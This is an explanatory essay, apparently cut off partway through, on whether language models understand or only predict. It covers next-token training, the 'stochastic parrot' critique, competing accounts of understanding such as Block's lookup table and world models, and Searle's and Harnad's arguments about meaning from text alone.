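# Could a future breakthrough give AI understanding and manipulation beyond statistical prediction?

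## What is the question, and how do today's systems work?

A language model is a neural network trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do many programs that write software or work through mathematical problems. Critics hold that such a system only estimates what usually comes next, however impressive its output, and that a further discovery is needed before a machine could understand anything or act with insight. Others hold that good enough prediction already requires understanding, and that the breakthrough has already happened. Some philosophers reject both views and hold that no computer program could understand anything, however it is built.

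Researchers have argued for years over whether AI systems understand or only predict. Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, debated the question for a lay audience in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*. According to *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), the dispute has lacked a criterion by which either side could lose. Part of the difficulty is that "it only predicts" can mean several things, and telling them apart requires knowing how the systems work.

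### Predicting the next token

Software first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts into three numbers. The model receives a sequence of these numbers and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

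Take the sentence "The glass fell off the table and ...". The probabilities below are invented, and each continuation counts as one token.

| Continuation | Probability | Loss if the text continues this way |
|---|---|---|
| broke | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| shattered | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| bounced | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| sang | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| all other tokens together | 0.0999 | depends on the token |

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is -ln 0.6 = 0.51 if the text continues with "broke" and -ln 0.05 = 3.0 if it continues with "bounced". The training procedure then changes the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating these steps over a very large amount of text is called pretraining.

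*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) defines the probability of a sequence as the product of p(x_k | x_1, ..., x_(k-1)) over all positions k, and the training loss as the sum of -log p(x_k | x_1, ..., x_(k-1)) over every token in the data. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.05 have a joint probability of 0.03 and a total loss of -ln 0.03 = 3.51, which is the sum of their separate losses.

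A model has the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose "broke" follows in 60% of such sentences and something else, counted as a single outcome, follows in the other 40%. A model that gives "broke" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67, while a more confident model that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.98. In this sense the procedure is statistical prediction, because it estimates what is likely to come next from regularities in past data. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) traces the idea to Claude Shannon's work on the statistics of language around 1950.

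Early language models predicted the next word from only the last few, and counting which words followed which was nearly enough for that. Longer passages are harder. In "The glass fell off the table onto a thick carpet, and when Anna picked it up it was still ...", a good prediction depends on the carpet, mentioned many words earlier, and on how glasses behave when they land on carpet. The Transformer, the network design behind all modern large language models, handles such dependencies with a mechanism called attention, which mixes information from earlier tokens into the representation of each later one. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the representation of "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier.

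The software generates text by picking a token from the model's probability distribution, appending it to the input and running the model again. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that the learned distribution differs from the text picked from it. Bland output may come from a rule that favors likely tokens, and the same model can produce much stranger text under another rule.

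### What developers add after pretraining

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. It may well follow a question with another question instead of an answer, since many documents contain lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses. This step, called instruction tuning, can use the same loss as pretraining on a different kind of text.

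Reinforcement learning changes the measure used in training. The system tries something, receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people's ratings of the model's responses. Lin points out that instruction tuning and human feedback change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter on top.

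In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score the model's attempts. If the task is to multiply 17 by 24, the model might write sixteen attempts, of which a checker marks the four that end in 408. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in those four. The score depends only on whether the answer is right, so a correct solution that nobody has written down scores as well as one from a textbook. But if all sixteen attempts fail, the score gives no direction for improvement, so the method depends on the model already having some competence from pretraining.

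Developers use training of this kind to produce reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. According to Keller and Eisenmann, these steps improve performance on tasks that involve logic and relations. The steps help because every token the model writes becomes part of its input. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and have both results available when it adds them.

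The last addition is tools. A surrounding program treats certain outputs as commands, runs a search, a calculation or a piece of code, and puts the result into the model's next input. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This is good evidence that a system's abilities can differ greatly from those of the model inside it, but poor evidence that the model has any deeper grasp of genetics, because the databases hold much of the information needed to answer the questions.

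A 2026 system is therefore no longer trained only to predict text. At each step, it still produces a probability for every possible next token. After reinforcement learning, however, those probabilities are closer to the odds that the system will take a given action than to estimates of how some body of text would continue.

### Three claims in "it only predicts"

The statement that a language model only predicts can mean three things. It can be about the training objective, meaning that developers adjusted the model to give high probability to the next token. It can be about the mechanism that training produced, meaning that the model works by recalling which words tend to follow which. Or it can be about the limits of ability, meaning that no system trained this way could ever do certain things, such as solve a new kind of problem. People often assert all three together, as though the claim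 about the objective proved the other two.

Networks trained to predict the next token can work in different ways. For example, two networks could be trained only on lines such as "274 + 358 = 632". There are one million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the training data contain 10,000 of them. One network works by recall, storing the 10,000 lines as a table. The other adds the digits column by column and carries. Both predict the answers in the training data perfectly, with the same loss, but only the second can answer the other 990,000 sums.

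Researchers have to investigate a real model to learn what kind of mechanism training has produced in it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Keller and Eisenmann write that the training objective reveals little about how a model accomplishes its task. They compare training to evolution, whose objectives come down to survival and reproduction but which produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The analogy shows only that simple objectives can have complicated products. For evidence about an actual model, they cite a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers traced the model's internal activity as it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an intermediate step for Texas before the step to Austin. Keller and Eisenmann concede that such tracing works only for some prompts, so it cannot show that the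 model handles every question this way.

Training on next-token prediction can also produce features that have no direct use for predicting the next token. A Transformer's later positions can draw on what it computed at earlier ones, so the loss on a later token can shape the earlier computation, an effect known as precaching. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) identifies circuit sharing as another way such features can arise. It also reports that in earlier experiments on certain synthetic tasks, networks computed only what was immediately useful.

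The claim about limits needs its own argument, and there are serious arguments on both sides. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* cites a proof that next-token predictors can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. The output format itself therefore doesn't impose a low ceiling, though training on ordinary text may not find the right function. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* argues for a real limit. It defines understanding through the coherence of a model's probabilities, using the idea of a Dutch book, a set of bets that exploits contradictory probabilities to guarantee a loss. It argues that the standard training objective has a defect that more data and larger models cannot remove, and that the only remedy is to add a term that works across contexts. A critic who accepts that definition has a reason to expect a ceiling, but the fact that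 developers trained the model to predict text is not enough by itself.

### Where the "stochastic parrot" came from

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known version of the critique. Most of the paper concerns the drawbacks of ever larger language models: energy use, training data too large to document, the reproduction of social biases, and research effort diverted from other approaches. In a passage on why readers find machine-written text coherent, Bender and colleagues describe a language model as stitching together linguistic forms from its training data according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

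Bender later explained the phrase "stochastic parrot" in an interview in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). She said the metaphor is better understood through the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, than through the bird, which surely has an inner life of some kind. "Stochastic" means randomised according to a probability distribution, so the phrase never implied word-for-word copying. She also recalled that in late 2020 most language models were components of larger systems, where they did tasks such as choosing the likeliest of several transcriptions of speech. She and her co-authors felt they were taking a risk by warning about models that produce text for people to read.

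The paper makes a claim about mechanism and a claim about limits. Besides the training objective, it supports them with experimental evidence and a theoretical argument. Systems of the time scored well on tests of language understanding, but other researchers had removed spurious cues from the test data and shown that the systems were exploiting those cues. That finding was about models such as Google's BERT, and later models need their own tests. The theoretical argument is that a language pairs forms with meanings, while the training data contain only forms. If this argument is sound, no increase in size will help a model that learns from text alone. In the interview, Bender still stood by the argument and described what goes on in large language models as form only.

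The paper also denied that a model's text rests on any model of the world. Researchers can test that claim by examining a model's internals, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, although it criticizes the standard objective, accepts that such work has weakened the view that models work by blind correlation. Lin objects more to the slogan than to the paper, because other people turned a phrase that summed up a broad social and technical critique into a complete theory of what language models are.

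### Manipulating symbols and objects

The critics who doubt AI's understanding also doubt its capacity for "manipulation", which here means changing symbols, ideas or physical objects to get an intended result, not influencing people.

Symbolic manipulation, such as rearranging an equation, repairing a program or constructing a proof, has a long history in theories of the mind. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, proposed that a "physical symbol system" has everything that general intelligent action requires. By "physical" they meant that a real machine or brain carries out the operations on symbols, which need not involve handling objects. Language models store information as long lists of numbers, without the explicit symbols of older AI programs. Yet Keller and Eisenmann report that AlphaProof, a system trained by reinforcement learning, reached silver-medal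 standard in formal proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bender and colleagues had granted that language models manipulate linguistic form, but objected that success at this had been mistaken for understanding.

Physical manipulation means moving things, as when a robot catches a falling glass. If the robot misjudges the glass's weight or the grip it needs, the glass may break, and the robot can't undo that by producing more text. A system may be good at manipulating symbols and bad at manipulating objects, or the reverse, so its ability to write a proof is little evidence that it can control a robot's hands.

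### Breakthroughs and qualitative shifts

A breakthrough is a new method or finding that allows something steady improvement of existing methods would not have. A qualitative shift is a change in the kind of thing a system does, rather than in how well it does it. Either can occur without the other, though discussions of AI often treat them as one event.

Steady scaling might produce a shift in how a model works. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes how the loss depends in an almost law-like way on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. We can learn little from such a smooth curve about what happens inside the model. In the addition example, a network could move from a stored table to a carrying procedure as its developers enlarged it, without any new method. Something similar may have happened with language. Keller and Eisenmann call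 it surprising that models trained on enough text could perform a vast range of tasks, when earlier systems had needed separate training for each.

A new method can also make a system much more efficient without changing the kind of task it performs. Bender and colleagues give the example of ELMo, a method from the late 2010s for representing words in context. On the task of labelling who did what to whom in a sentence, a system with ELMo reached its best score after 10 passes through the training data, compared with 486 without it.

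Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is harder to classify. The general technique is older than today's chatbots. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, improved by playing against itself and found moves that human players had hardly explored. Using the technique on language models could count as a breakthrough or as the steady extension of a known method, depending on how new something must be to qualify as a breakthrough. Two forecasters could therefore agree on what happened in AI over a decade and still disagree about whether there was a breakthrough.

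## What would count as understanding?

People can disagree about whether AI understands language because they mean different things by "understanding". In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites the result as a sign of how divided the field is. But each respondent had to decide what counted as non-trivial, so two people with identical beliefs about how the models work could have given opposite answers.

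### Does system S understand target T?

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) ask whether a particular system S understands a particular target T, rather than whether machines understand in general. S might be a class of systems, such as language models, or one trained model, such as GPT-4. It might also be a trained model with tools, or a model together with the person who prompts it. A claim that is true of GeneGPT with its databases may be false of the language model alone, so the choice of S matters. T must also be chosen carefully, because a system could understand English grammar and still understand little about the medicines that an English text describes.

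There are two core accounts of understanding. Model-based accounts define it by what a system has inside, such as a representation of how the parts of the thing being understood depend on one another, while ability-based accounts define it by what the system can do. Either account can also require that the system acquired its representations or abilities through the right kind of connection to the thing being understood, that it has had relevant subjective experiences, or both. For example, an experience requirement might be that a system must have felt grief to understand a grieving person. Hybrid accounts combine several of these elements.

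On a model-based account, a test score is only evidence of understanding, just as a thermometer reading is only evidence of a fever. On an ability-based account, performance on the test may be the understanding itself, or part of it.

Chen and colleagues offer a five-step procedure for checking claims about understanding. They also discuss GPT-4's score on the American bar exam, which put it in the top 10%. Applied to the claim that GPT-4 therefore understands law, the steps look like this:

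1. Specify the system. Is it GPT-4 alone, or GPT-4 with a search engine for case law?
2. Specify the target. Is it the legal rules that the exam covers, or the work of advising a client?
3. Choose a notion of understanding, including any requirement about history or experience.
4. Compare the evidence with that notion, and narrow the claim if the evidence doesn't reach far enough. The score bears directly on the ability to answer exam questions. It is indirect evidence of what the model has inside, and no evidence that the model has ever dealt with a client.
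5. State the claim that remains.

GPT-4 answers bar exam questions better than most candidates. In a human, the same score is usually evidence of broader competence, because people who pass also tend to have relevant knowledge and experience. We can't assume that a machine with that score has them too.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues compare the accounts using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of measured falls, with entries for 1 second, 2 seconds and so on. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On the same test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the questions correctly and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION can do worse because its formula ignores air resistance, while the measurements in the table include its effect.

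Two imaginary scientists accept these facts but disagree about what they mean. Dr Benchmark treats performance as at least part of understanding and favors LOOK-UP. Dr Decode favors EQUATION, whose formula captures something about why objects fall as they do.

Suppose someone asks about a fall of 2.5 seconds, and the table has entries for 2 and 3 seconds but none between them. EQUATION computes 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5² = 30.6 meters, while LOOK-UP has no answer to return.

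On a model-based account, EQUATION understood better than LOOK-UP even before the new question revealed the missing entry. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time, so that an object falls four times as far in twice the time, while LOOK-UP has only separate numbers. It is hard, though, to specify which internal properties matter and to find them in a real system. Those properties must also affect what the system does. Most people would hesitate to say that someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if a brain scan showed that the law was encoded somewhere. Philosophers also disagree about whether the internal model has to be true. EQUATION describes a fall without air, which is false of nearly every fall on Earth, but some philosophers hold that such idealizations are often what helps people understand.

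On an ability-based account, the ranking depends on which questions count as tests of the ability. LOOK-UP ranks higher if only the original test counts, and EQUATION ranks higher if the ability includes times that aren't in the table. If the original test had 100 questions, adding ten about missing times would be enough to reverse the ranking. LOOK-UP would still have 83 correct answers, now out of 110, or 75.5%, while EQUATION would stay at 76% if it kept its success rate.

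The comparison becomes harder if LOOK-UP averages the two nearest entries when a time is missing. Without air resistance, an object falls 19.6 meters in 2 seconds and 44.1 meters in 3 seconds, so the program would answer 31.9 meters for 2.5 seconds, an error of about 4%. A lenient examiner might accept that. The program would still fail at 10 seconds if its table stopped at 5, because it would have no later entry to average. Ability therefore comes in degrees, and a finite test can't show exactly how far it extends. For example, EQUATION's success with a steel ball in a vacuum doesn't show that it can handle a feather in air.

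The result is different if understanding requires a historical connection to the thing understood. LOOK-UP has a direct connection to falling objects because its entries come from real falls. That might justify saying that it understands falls of those durations under those conditions, but hardly that it understands gravity. Chen and colleagues don't specify where EQUATION's formula came from. If a programmer copied it from a textbook, the program is connected to real falls through the scientists who measured them. If a random generator produced it, there is no such connection, and EQUATION fails the requirement even though it still outputs 30.6 meters.

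Making understanding depend on a system's history can seem odd in physics, but it has more appeal elsewhere. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. Another person, Alex B., is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state, but the system has never met her. Anyone who says that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history, since nothing in its internals or abilities distinguishes between them.

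Requiring experience for understanding doesn't readily settle whether either program understands. Neither is described as having any experience, and the answer for 2.5 seconds doesn't change that. The requirement is more plausible for understanding things such as love or grief, but there is no widely accepted way to measure experience in a machine. Even in those cases, experience might only be how someone forms the right internal model, and then the model would be the understanding.

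### A table without gaps

EQUATION beats LOOK-UP at 2.5 seconds because the table has a gap. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a table without gaps, designed for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, and Block imagines a very large team of programmers listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth from one of them.

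The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could say, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it in the list. If he is right, whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Block is writing about intelligence, but his argument also challenges ability-based accounts of understanding, because a list that contains every answer would pass any test. John Searle had a similar aim in his Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person answers messages in Chinese by following written instructions.

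An obvious objection is that this argument would rule out intelligence in every computer, since people program them all. Block replies that programmers could instead build in general methods of learning and problem-solving. The machine would then produce replies that nobody had thought of in advance, and the intelligence would be its own. He answers the charge that he is merely redefining "intelligence" with the case of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones appears brilliant until someone learns his method, so our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performance. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that the nature of its linguistic behavior, rather than its internal processes, shows this.

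Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle. In practice, its table would be far too large to build. If the judge has just 1,000 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, the table needs 1,000^30, or 10^90, branches, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A real machine that conversed sensibly about anything would therefore have to produce its replies by a method that needs far less storage. Block's argument counts against defining understanding as behavior, but sufficiently varied behavior is still good evidence of what is happening inside a machine.

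Success on a narrow test is much weaker evidence of understanding, because the test can have shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a task in which BERT had to choose the statement that fitted a short argument. BERT exploited words such as "not", which helped predict the correct choice. Without those cues, it did little better than guessing.

### "What if things had been different?"

Some ability-based accounts test understanding with a particular kind of question. For James Woodward, a philosopher of science, seeing how things are connected means being able to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" *Understanding Understanding* (2024) instead proposes a general framework in which the questions, the acceptable answers and the explanations can vary with the subject.

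Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) give the example of a plant whose height Y depends on the water X1 and the fertilizer X2 it receives:

Y = a1X1 + a2X2 + U

Here a1 and a2 are the effects of one more unit of water and of fertilizer, and U stands for unknown sources of error. If a1 were, say, 3 centimeters per liter, another liter of water would have made the plant about 3 centimeters taller. The formula is far from a law of nature, but Hitchcock and Woodward still count it as explanatory if it is approximately correct for some changes in water and fertilizer, because it then shows what the height depends on. A correlation between water and height doesn't always show what would happen if somebody changed the watering.

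LOOK-UP can answer a few questions of this kind. For example, its table gives the distance an object would have fallen in 3 seconds instead of 2. But it has no entry for a fall on the Moon, where g is about 1.62. If its programmer made g adjustable, EQUATION can calculate that an object falling there for 2.5 seconds would travel 0.5 × 1.62 × 2.5² = 5.1 meters. Neither program can predict a fall through thicker air, because neither has a variable for air. So by Woodward's criterion, EQUATION understands more about falling than LOOK-UP, and a program with a term for air resistance would understand still more.

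The criterion describes an ability, but a system will usually need some internal structure to meet it. *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"* describes how scientific inquiry helps someone understand a machine, an economy or an organism by supplying variables for the possible states of its parts and equations for how the parts directly depend on one another. A system that contained and used such equations would also satisfy a model-based account.

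Mitchell and Krakauer's account of human understanding includes both internal structure and ability. They argue that people understand through concepts, which are mental models of categories, situations, events and themselves. These concepts form a hierarchy that includes knowledge of what causes what. This knowledge lets people make reliable predictions in new situations, draw analogies, reason about what might have been, test hypotheses by acting on the world, and explain what they know to others.

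Mitchell and Krakauer use planetary motion as an example. Ptolemy described the planets' paths with circles moving on circles. Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the motion by gravity. Each step made the description more compact, and Newton's also gave a cause. Compactness matters because people usually have little data. A language model can store an enormous number of correlations and use them on problems that people would solve with a few concepts.

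In 2022, Mitchell and Krakauer judged that AI systems lacked these abilities, apart from limited signs of them in the largest models. They were assessing models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, so later systems need fresh evidence, but the account itself doesn't depend on that judgment. Mitchell and Krakauer also leave open whether enough correlations could serve the same function as concepts. If so, they suggest, we might speak of a new, nonhuman form of understanding. A system that relied on such correlations could understand fully on an ability-based account, but not on a model-based account that requires compact causal concepts, however well it performed.

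### Is a world model enough?

A popular claim in AI research is that a system understands its subject if it has a world model, an internal representation of an environment's states and how they change. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) describes Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa as looking for AI systems that reliably show consistent world models and so show understanding. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, wrote in 2023 that language models understand the world to some extent, citing a model trained on the board game Othello.

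In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use three examples from philosophy to argue that a world model falls short of human-level understanding. They reject a representation of states and transitions as a definition of understanding, but they don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

#### The domino computer

Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer built from dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, an operator places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. Falling dominoes carry signals through loops that try out possible divisors. If a loop finds a divisor, a path called the divisor stretch falls, and otherwise a different path called the prime stretch falls.

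With 641 dominoes, the divisor stretch stays up. A world model that tracks each domino can represent that a given domino in that stretch stood because none of its neighbors fell, and can trace this back step by step to the start. Gupta and Pruthi argue that this history misses the explanation, which is that 641 is prime. A person who grasps this needs to know very little about the dominoes. They only need to check that none of the nine primes up to 23 divides 641, because if 641 were composite, it would have a prime factor no greater than its square root, about 25.3.

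The example is also a problem for Woodward's criterion. We could use a perfect simulation of the dominoes to answer "what if there had been 642?" by running the fall again, and it would correctly predict that the divisor stretch falls. We could also use it to answer questions that the fact about primes does not cover, such as what would happen if someone glued down a particular domino. *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) makes the general objection that early versions of Woodward's theory can show that a high-level explanation is relevant, but don't appear to show why it would ever be better than a detailed physical one. To prefer "641 is prime", we need to value something besides the number of such questions answered, such as the compactness that Mitchell and Krakauer emphasize. The same fact would also explain the output of an electronic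 computer running the same test, where a model of dominoes would be useless.

#### Checking a proof

The second example comes from Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want to know both that each step of a proof is valid and why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi illustrate this with Don Zagier's 1990 proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For example, 13 = 3² + 2², and 641 = 25² + 4².

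For such a prime p, Zagier takes all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz = p. For 13, these are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). He gives a rule that pairs off the triples and always leaves exactly one without a partner, so the number of triples is odd. He then pairs them differently, by swapping y and z. An odd number of triples can't all have partners, so the swap must leave at least one unchanged, and in that triple y and z are equal. For 13, that triple is (3, 1, 1), and the equation becomes 13 = 3² + 4 × 1 × 1 = 3² + 2².

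Someone can check all of this and still not know why anyone would think of those triples. Gupta and Pruthi treat a world model of the proof as a chain of logical states connected by valid transitions. Such a model is enough to verify the conclusion, but not to identify the key step, explain why that step was a natural one to try, or summarize the strategy as counting one set in two ways. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad included these abilities in his proposed list of signs that someone understands a proof.

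#### Bohr's atom

Heated elements give off light at sharply separated frequencies, whereas classical physics predicted a continuous spread. In 1913, Niels Bohr explained the separate frequencies by proposing that electrons circle the nucleus only in certain fixed orbits and emit light when they jump to a lower one. The energy of the light equals the difference in energy between the two orbits, so only certain frequencies appear. A system could simulate these jumps without any indication of why Bohr proposed them. Karl Popper held that a person who learns Bohr's theory without knowing about the problem it addressed doesn't understand it as a solution to that problem.

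The domino and Bohr examples both depend on what the system is supposed to understand. A model that tracks every domino may well understand how the dominoes move and still not understand what the machine computes. A simulation of the atom might likewise understand the atom as Bohr described it, but not his theory as a response to a puzzle about light. Gupta and Pruthi therefore have a strong case that a world model of one thing isn't enough for understanding another, but a weaker case against the narrower claim that the system understands the things it models.

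#### Adding abstract states

Gupta and Pruthi consider a reply that defends the popular claim by allowing a world model to include more than physical objects. It could also contain a state for "641 is prime", linked to the dominoes, or states for the spectral lines, linked to the orbits. Human mental models surely contain such abstractions, so it seems arbitrary to forbid them in a machine.

They answer that this makes the claim almost impossible to refute. Whenever a world model fails to capture some part of understanding, a defender of the claim can add another state that does. The whole explanation would then come from the states, and the claim would only be that a world model understands if someone builds understanding into it.

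This answer works against a defender who adds states after each failure. It is weaker against a researcher who says in advance that a particular network represents whether a number is prime, and that changing this representation will change the network's answers in a specific way, because that prediction can fail. But this researcher is no longer claiming that any world model is enough, and has to say which abstractions understanding requires.

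### What would have to change

A new method could satisfy one account of understanding without satisfying the others. For example, training a model on a robot's own experience would change the model's history even if its abilities stayed the same.

| Account or requirement | What a breakthrough would have to change | What evidence could show it | Could the shift be gradual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | The system's internal workings, from stored associations to a representation of how the target's parts depend on one another | Researchers find the representation, and altering it changes the output as they predicted | Yes, as the system represents more relations or more basic ones, but a sudden switch from a table to a rule is also possible |
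| Ability-based | The range of cases that the system can handle | Success on new kinds of cases, in tests that block shortcuts | Yes, because the range can widen little by little |
| Woodward's criterion | The range of changes whose effects the system can work out | Correct answers about changes that an experiment or simulation can check | Yes, one variable at a time, as when EQUATION gains a term for air resistance |
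| Causal concepts (Mitchell and Krakauer) | The system's reliance on huge stores of correlations, in favor of compact causal models that carry over to new situations | Learning from little data, together with internal evidence of the causal model | Yes, though a single new concept, such as gravity, can reorganize a whole subject |
| Added requirement: history | The way the system acquires its representations and abilities | Records of its training data and interactions, since a test score alone can't show where an ability came from | Yes, as its connections to the target become more numerous or more direct |
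| Added requirement: experience | Whether the system has the relevant subjective experience | No widely accepted measure exists | Unknown. Experience might vary in breadth and intensity, but that doesn't settle whether it could begin by degrees |

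## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

A language model trained only on text has processed the word "lemon" many thousands of times without any contact with a lemon. If understanding something requires the right kind of connection to it, such a model may be unable to understand lemons. Three well-known arguments are meant to show something like this. John Searle's is about computer programs in general, Stevan Harnad's is about symbols with no link to perception, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's is about training data. A new method could therefore overcome one objection without overcoming the others.

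### The Chinese Room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The programs could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though the story never states this, because they stored general information about restaurants. Some AI researchers claimed that these programs literally understood the stories.

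Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested that claim by imagining himself as the computer. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols by their shapes and which symbols to pass out of the room. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he passes out answers. He knows none of this, yet his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument then runs as follows:

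1. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding Chinese, whatever runs it.

Searle meant his argument to cover every possible program. If the program were a language model, the rule book would list the model's parameters, and he would multiply and add. A model with a billion parameters needs roughly two billion such operations per token, so at one operation a second he would take about 63 years to produce one token.

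Put that way, it seems less obvious that the man doing the sums is the one to ask whether anything understands Chinese. According to the systems reply, he is only one component, and the whole system of person, rules, notes and stored symbols understands. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He adds that the reply would attribute understanding to far too many things. His stomach also processes information at some level of description, and he sees no principled reason for his critics to deny that it understands.

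Searle's answer assumes that a person must understand whatever a system inside him understands, which is open to doubt. A laptop can simulate an old games console that runs games the laptop's own operating system can't. Searle insists that the parts of him that handle English and Chinese are nothing alike, because the English part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. But the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese part has anything more than that, so his critics can fairly accuse him of begging the question, as he accuses them.

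Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle points out that this robot reply concedes that handling symbols isn't enough, since it adds causal relations with the outside world. He also thinks the addition adds no understanding. Some of the symbols that reach him in the room might come from the robot's camera, and some that he passes out might move its legs, but he would still only be following rules about the symbols' shapes, as before.

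If Searle is right, no purely computational breakthrough could produce understanding, whether it was a larger model, a better training objective or a new network design. Machines could still understand, because he regarded people as machines that do. He thought an artifact with the same causal powers as a brain would understand too, perhaps even one with a quite different chemistry, and he called the choice of materials an empirical question. The breakthrough would have to be in what the machine is physically made of and how that works.

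However, Searle's argument gives no reason to think that programs will never prove new theorems or run a laboratory. He grants that the program's answers are perfect, so a program that did these things would not be evidence against him.

### The dictionary and the zebra

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, treats the Chinese Room as one example of a narrower problem, which he illustrates with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. Each entry leads only to more symbols. Learning a second language this way would be difficult but perhaps possible, since people have deciphered ancient scripts using a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way. In a footnote he adds that access to all of Chinese literature would make no difference. That is much like the situation of a language model in pretraining,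 which learns from a large body of text.

The argument's first premise is that a symbol's shape is arbitrary, so it doesn't indicate what the symbol stands for. The second is that a definition consists of more symbols, so it can convey meaning only if some of them already have meaning. The conclusion is that a system with only symbols can never acquire its first meaning. Such a system lacks grounding, a connection between symbols and the things they are about.

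Harnad also proposed a way to ground words in perception. A person who sees horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on the retina. These copies are enough to tell two horses apart, but recognizing an animal as a horse requires a detector for the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. The word "horse" becomes a label for whatever sets off that detector. If "stripes" is grounded in the same way, a description such as "zebra = horse + stripes" grounds "zebra" too. Someone who has never seen a zebra could then use the description to recognize one.

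On this view, a system needs to be able to pick out what its words refer to. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the feature detectors this requires. He concentrated on the senses but expected movement to matter as much. Engineers could build such a system, and others could test whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its words name. Harnad accepted that passing the test would not guarantee subjective meaning.

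He also limited the problem to models of the human mind. If symbols alone produced all the performance AI researchers wanted, he saw no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. He thought grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. His position is far weaker than the claim, sometimes based on his argument, that an ungrounded system must fail at reasoning or conversation.

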